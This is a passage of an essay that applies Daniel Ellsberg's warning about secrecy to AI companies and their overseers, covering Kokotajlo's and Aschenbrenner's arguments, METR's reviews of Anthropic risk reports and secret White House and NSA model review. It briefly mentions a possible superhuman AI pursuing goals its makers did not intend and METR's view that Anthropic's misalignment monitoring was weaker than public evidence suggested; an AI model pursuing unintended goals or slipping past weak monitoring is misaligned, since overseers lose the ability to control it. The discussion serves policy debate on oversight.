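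Now suppose the insider ignores the outsider and starts from even odds. The same report then raises the odds of success to 2 to 1, or a chance of 2 in 3, and the policy looks like a good bet. An insider who had listened to the outsider would reach that figure only if the report were eight times as likely under success as under failure. But an insider who overrates the report because it is secret may treat it as that strong, and so reach 2 in 3 even after listening.

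This also answers Ellsberg's question about what the outsider would say if he knew what the insider knows. In the invented case, the answer takes only one multiplication, so the exercise isn't torturous. Real cases are harder because the insider must know what the outsider's view is based on. Suppose the outsider would have given even odds, but lowered his estimate to 1 in 5 only because the government publicly denied holding talks with the other side. If the insider knows the denial is a cover story, he should disregard the outsider's estimate and settle on 2 in 3.

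The calculation can also fail in the other direction. According to an article in the CIA's professional journal, agents sometimes dupe intelligence officers into sending in reports made up from newspaper clippings and invention. If the outsider has read the same newspapers, the secret report adds nothing, and the insider who doubles the odds is counting the same evidence twice. This is hard to notice because the secret label suggests that the information came from a source the outsider could not see.

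Some secret information is strong enough evidence to justify discounting almost any opinion formed without it. In 1946 US Army codebreakers read the first of several thousand Soviet intelligence messages, later known as VENONA, which identified spies inside the American government. President Truman continued to denounce the charges against Alger Hiss and Harry Dexter White, both of whom appear in the messages under cover names. *Secrecy*, a history that a US government commission published in 1997, concludes that Truman was apparently never told about the messages. Anyone who had read them was right to discount his opinion of the charges, and that of every journalist who agreed with him.

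VENONA is a poor model for most policy questions, though, because the messages bore directly on a question of fact, which was who was passing information to Moscow. No intercepted message could have established that bombing would make North Vietnam give up. The history also describes the harm done by keeping VENONA secret. Americans argued for years about Soviet spying without reliable evidence, even though Moscow had learned of the codebreaking early on from its own spy.

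Secrecy can also help officials learn from one another. An article in War on the Rocks argues that advisers are franker when they can contradict their superiors in private. This is plausible, though the secrecy helps only the people included in the discussion. Ellsberg relied on a similar effect when he wrote a confidential options paper for Kissinger.

### Clearing trusted outsiders

The obvious remedy is to let some outsiders see the secrets, so that insiders can consult them. Francis Bator, a Harvard professor who had joined the protest to Kissinger over Cambodia, urged Kissinger to do this in a letter of 8 July 1971. The *New York Times* had begun publishing the Pentagon Papers less than a month before, and Bator had read that the White House planned to cut clearances in response.

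The letter survives in a declassified file, *Letter to Francis M. Bator from Henry A. Kissinger* (1971). Bator wanted the government to keep "the right set of outsiders" available at short notice, and he named Schelling among them. He argued that a long list of cleared people was less dangerous than it looked, because the official in charge of a subject could still decide which of them needed to know about it. Clearing someone again cost about $10,000, took time and involved asking the neighbours whether he had become a drunk. Many experienced people would refuse to go through that for a routine request. Bator also feared that once the government had shortened the list, it would be tempted to keep critics off it. He expected younger people to suffer most, because they could not write to Kissinger about it.

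The next day he added an example of his own. A congressional subcommittee had asked him to testify on Britain's entry into the European Common Market, and he wanted Kissinger's staff to brief him first, including on classified details.

Bator still held his clearances when he wrote, but he had not looked at a classified document for many months. Kissinger replied that Bator's views were "both timely and welcome". An aide had drafted the reply and described it as "non-substantive" in her covering note.

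Bator's proposal would have spared an insider much of the guesswork, but only with people insiders already trusted. His examples included Dean Acheson, a former secretary of state. Someone who knew a Vietnamese province from driving its roads but had never worked in Washington would not have been on the list. The proposal also carried the risk that had prompted the letter. Ellsberg had been a cleared outsider of this kind when he wrote the questions for NSSM-1 at Kissinger's request, and he copied the Pentagon Papers from the safe RAND had given him to keep them in.

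## How the warning is applied to AI companies and their overseers

Ellsberg was still telling the story of his warning to Kissinger in talks four decades later. The blogger Kevin Drum heard about one of these talks in 2010 and reprinted the speech in Mother Jones' *Daniel Ellsberg on the Limits of Knowledge*, calling the story one of his favourites. In 2015 someone copied a longer version, including the comparison with Circe that Drum had cut, into a quotations thread on an online forum popular with people who worry about AI.

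The speech later came up in an online discussion of AI companies. One participant had seen it in a private chat group, next to extracts from James Thomson's 1968 essay "How Could Vietnam Happen?", and posted both. This copy left out the middle of the speech, including Ellsberg's estimate that insiders discover the limits of secret information after two or three years, so the damage sounds permanent.

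### Thomson's essay and the reply about OpenAI

Thomson had worked on East Asia in the State Department and the White House under Kennedy and Johnson. He wanted to explain why the government kept escalating the war even though some senior officials doubted it. One reason he gave was the "domestication of dissenters". Doubters wanted to keep their positions and their colleagues wanted a clear conscience, so the colleagues welcomed dissent. When George Ball, the undersecretary of state, began to express doubts, they encouraged him to become the in-house devil's advocate. They asked him to speak from time to time, which let him feel he had fought for what was right and let them feel they had given him a fair hearing, but the escalation continued. Thomson admitted that things might have got worse faster if Ball had kept quiet.

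He called his other answer the "effectiveness" trap. An official's influence depends on his reputation for effectiveness, which he can lose by objecting too often. He therefore saves his objections for a later, more important fight, but when it comes he has the same reason to stay silent. He is also reluctant to resign in protest, because he would lose whatever influence he has left.

Neither effect requires secrecy. Ellsberg's insiders stop listening to people who lack their information, whereas Thomson's listen politely to one another and change nothing.

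A former OpenAI employee replied to the two extracts, from Thomson and Ellsberg, that "this is totally going on at OpenAI", and probably at other companies trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system that matches people across all or nearly all cognitive tasks. Asked which extract that meant, the former employee said Thomson's, and added that Ellsberg's effect "might set in as well" as secrecy increased. This is one person's testimony for Thomson's account and a guess about Ellsberg's, so it does not confirm Ellsberg's warning.

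The former employee described being outspoken at OpenAI but still often holding back criticisms that seemed true and important, for fear of losing credibility. The employee said dissenters made polite versions of their points, and the majority heard them out and then found a reason to carry on. Another participant thought Thomson should have explained what harm this does, since Thomson's account, read literally, describes people who disagreed coming to meetings and feeling comfortable there.

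### The argument over secret development

Few other writers on AI seem to cite the warning. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, reached a similar conclusion in April 2025 without mentioning Ellsberg, in AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*. He guessed that companies typically announced a new AI capability three to nine months after developing it. He expected a company that built AGI to keep it secret for longer, because its leaders would fear a public backlash, faster competition and being shut down.

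During that time only a few dozen people would be responsible for finding out whether the system was safe. A similarly small group of executives and White House officials would decide which of their concerns to take seriously. Kokotajlo expected the company to protect itself against whistleblowers by telling the president early, since a president who already knew the secret would see a whistleblower as a traitor. The White House would bring in few outside experts because any of them might leak. He thought the most likely result was a superhuman AI system with goals its makers had not intended, run by people who believed it was safe.

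Kokotajlo once favoured secrecy himself, because he thought openness would set off a race. He changed his mind when he concluded that rivals were already racing about as hard as they could and that China would find out anyway. He points out that the Manhattan Project kept its work secret from Congress but not from the Soviet Union.

He wants companies to publish their internal test scores and their case for believing their systems are safe. He also wants them to give at least ten thousand outside researchers monitored access to the models the companies use internally, and to let employees criticise the safety case in public without asking permission. The model weights, the file of numbers that makes up a finished model, would stay secret.

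Kokotajlo worries mainly that too few people would check the work, while Ellsberg worried about what secrecy does to the people who do check it. If Ellsberg is right, a small group of insiders would check the work less well than its size suggests. Kokotajlo's proposals would help with this too, because outsiders would already know most of what insiders know, and insiders would not have to guess what outsiders would say if they knew more. But insiders could still ignore them, and Kokotajlo accepts that the same few people would make the decisions.

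One reader objected that American companies do not spy on each other as well as the Soviet Union spied on the Manhattan Project. The reader argued that publishing test scores and opening up internal models could therefore show a company's domestic rivals which research was worth copying, even if China learned nothing new. Another reader replied that people in the industry mostly know what is going on already. The two disagree about how much the published information would speed rivals up, which nobody has measured.

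Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had also worked at OpenAI, argued for much tighter secrecy in 2024. In "Lock Down the Labs", a chapter of Situational Awareness, he complained that thousands of people had access to the companies' most important secrets and that some discussed them at parties. He thought only dozens of people at a company needed the details of any one breakthrough. He wanted security clearances, constant monitoring, strict separation between teams, and researchers working in sealed rooms like those governments use for secret intelligence.

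His argument also concerned safety, because an American company with a lead of one or two years over China could slow down and make a dangerous system safe, but one with a lead of one or two months could not. He answered the objection that such measures would slow research by saying that the country would do better to keep 90 per cent of its speed than to have everything stolen. Ellsberg would object instead that strict separation makes each team an outsider to the others, so a researcher may be unable to get a second opinion from someone in the same building.

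Aschenbrenner predicted that the companies would leak key AGI breakthroughs to China within 12 to 24 months, or by the middle of 2026. In December 2026 some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones, according to Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters story. He feared a gap that short, but leaks may not have caused it, because Chinese companies could also have caught up through their own research or by training on the outputs of American models.

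### How much insiders at AI companies know

An insider has more reason to discount outsiders if he knows a great deal that they don't. In *How useful is the information you get*, an essay for the AI safety group Redwood Research, Buck and Anders estimate how much more people at frontier AI companies, which build the most capable models, know than outsiders. Buck, an outside researcher, guesses that working at one would teach him about as much as seeing two and a half months into the future. Company staff he asked gave a similar figure.

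He thinks the most valuable inside knowledge is how companies train their models to behave well and what goes wrong when they try. This knowledge has moderately changed some employees' views on the danger, while others say it made little difference. He ranks early knowledge of what new models can do second. OpenAI finished the main stage of GPT-4's training about seven months before releasing it, and kept its first reasoning model, o1, secret for ten months. Competition has since pushed companies to release models sooner. Anthropic decided not to release its Mythos model, but still published test results a month after its staff began using the model.

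A lag of two and a half months is short compared with the age of the secrets Ellsberg released, some of which were more than twenty years old. But Buck hears a lot of gossip and talks to company researchers all the time, so most outsiders, including most legislators, must be much further behind than he is.

AI companies also find out sooner when they are wrong. Once a company releases a model, users quickly discover things the staff missed, and the success of ChatGPT surprised even people who had worked on it. Ellsberg's colleagues could read secret cables for years without a comparable check. An AI researcher may therefore need much less than two or three years to learn the limits of inside information.

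Company secrets also leak more easily. Ellsberg faced an espionage charge, whereas an AI company can fire an employee who talks but, according to Aschenbrenner, cannot threaten him with prison. Criminal law still offers companies some protection, since Aschenbrenner also mentions the arrest of a man accused of stealing AI code from Google. But a researcher who joins a competitor takes much of what he knows with him, and Buck often hears about one company from friends at another. People who change employers and gossip this much are less likely to think that all outsiders are fools.

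These protections could weaken as AI advances. A company whose AI was speeding up its research might pull so far ahead that it no longer needed to release its best models, and Buck expects the gossip to dry up too. Outsiders would then be furthest behind when the most important decisions were being made.

Three researchers at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, read the internal version of a report by Anthropic on the risks of its own models. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that the risk of catastrophe was probably low, though mainly because the models' abilities were limited. But examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version made them think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

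An insider who dismisses a critic tends to assume that the critic would change his mind if he saw the secret material. In this case, seeing it made the critics more worried. The review was fairly brief and relied on a single document, so it is a small piece of evidence, but it is close to the experiment that Ellsberg's insider can only imagine. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or cut parts of it, but did neither.

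In November METR published a later study, on how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, for which the company had shared much more information. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that this time Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to keep it from other AI developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions and describe what was missing. It adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. It also says that Anthropic's own researchers were very unsure about the evidence, so they at least had not made the new insider's mistake of thinking that secret information settles the question.

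Anthropic's public report was more definite than its private one. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the two. The public version said that AI was making the company's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate of just under two, which Anthropic thought was more likely to be too high than too low, but it added that a figure above two was plausible. The public sentence was defensible, and very different from the lies McNaughton and Ellsberg wrote about the drone. But it left out a doubt that mattered, because METR, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), thought Anthropic's models had plausibly crossed the company's own early warning threshold.

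METR's researchers are much like the outsiders with security clearances whom Bator wanted Kissinger to keep. The arrangement has the same weakness as Bator's plan, because Anthropic decides whom to let in and how much of the evidence they can publish.

### Secret dealings between the government and AI companies

On 4 August 2026 the White House met with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia to discuss how the government would review powerful AI models before release. SiliconANGLE's *White House, AI firms keep safety framework talks private* (2026) reported that the White House had no plans to publish the details. Semafor reported that the government was asking companies to submit their most powerful models 30 days before release. Only participating companies would see the rules, according to AI Now Institute's *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook*.

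Members of Congress attacked the administration's approach as "ad-hoc", Tucker (2026) reported the next day in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms*. In early September, Allen (2026) announced in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* that the campaign group Protect Democracy had sued for information about the rules. The rules were still unpublished in mid-October, when Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders could not establish, among other things, who had access to them.

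Semafor's columnist criticised the secrecy but doubted that the government was hiding much, because it had not yet worked out how to test the models. The columnist may be right, but outsiders cannot tell whether secret rules are thorough. A legislator who assumes that the experts have a proper plan may defer to them, much as Ellsberg's newcomer assumes that presidents had good secret reasons for their actions.

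The government also silenced the civilian office that tests AI models, a small centre in the Commerce Department with a budget of $10 million a year. The White House told it to delete an announcement about its agreements with three AI companies, stop communicating with the public and stay out of meetings with other agencies, according to a story carried by KEYT, a Californian television station. By November the centre had stopped publishing its research and had no permanent head. In ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had also asked the centre's officials to report informally to a White House office.

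Ellsberg wanted Kissinger to compare rival answers. Keeping the centre out of meetings between agencies makes that harder, and so would a proposal by some officials to send model testing through the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and breaks codes. The NSA has far more technical staff than the centre, which is a practical reason to use it, but a president who relies on it alone has no independent office to contradict it.

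Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who now works on policy at OpenAI, objects to giving intelligence agencies this role. According to Richmond's *New OpenAI Hire Warns Government Monopoly on AI*, Ball told the podcast *The Cognitive Revolution* that about fifteen people were improvising AI policy without deep knowledge of the field, and that secret testing could lead to the government controlling access to the best models. He called the possible consequences for civil liberties "very scary". OpenAI sells access to such models, so it has an interest in the outcome. Ball does not make Ellsberg's argument, but it applies to the situation he describes, because officials with little expertise have the most to learn from outsiders, and secret testing makes outsiders harder to consult.

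The NSA was already more involved than the public knew. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the agency sometimes slows the release of new models and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several. VandeHei compares the arrangement to "a secret regulatory regime". Since the summer, Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had also been telling the agency that their AI was making unexpectedly fast progress on the mathematics behind encryption. The companies had not broken encryption, but they believed they plausibly could with enough computing power, and the administration asked them to pause.

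VandeHei could not establish whether all three companies had agreed. Reuters' anonymous sources said they had, and that Anthropic had been holding off since October and Google since November. Both accounts describe who had the information and what they did with it, but not how officials treated advice from people who lacked it, so they cannot show whether the effect Ellsberg described has occurred.

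The argument for secrecy here is a good one. Someone who doesn't know that a code is weak will give bad advice about how soon to replace it, and publishing the details could help an attacker. VandeHei approves of how the government handled the matter, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said it was right to decide "who sees what when". But researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic found weaknesses independently, which suggests that others will find them too. The security expert Christopher Soghoian told Reuters that foreign companies would do the research Americans could not. Secrecy also delays repairs. Google and Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, sped up their move to stronger encryption after the NSA and American technology companies issued a public warning on 2 December.

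The NSA is now considering going further, Geo News reports. The agency has shown AI companies draft rules that would require security clearances for sensitive work on cryptography and give it a first look at any significant finding. Reuters could not determine whether the government means to make the rules binding. If they become binding, some AI researchers will work under the conditions Ellsberg described to Kissinger, with official secrets they cannot discuss with most of their colleagues. Some foreign cryptographers could lose access to their own results, and officials who held those results could not discuss them with the people who found them.
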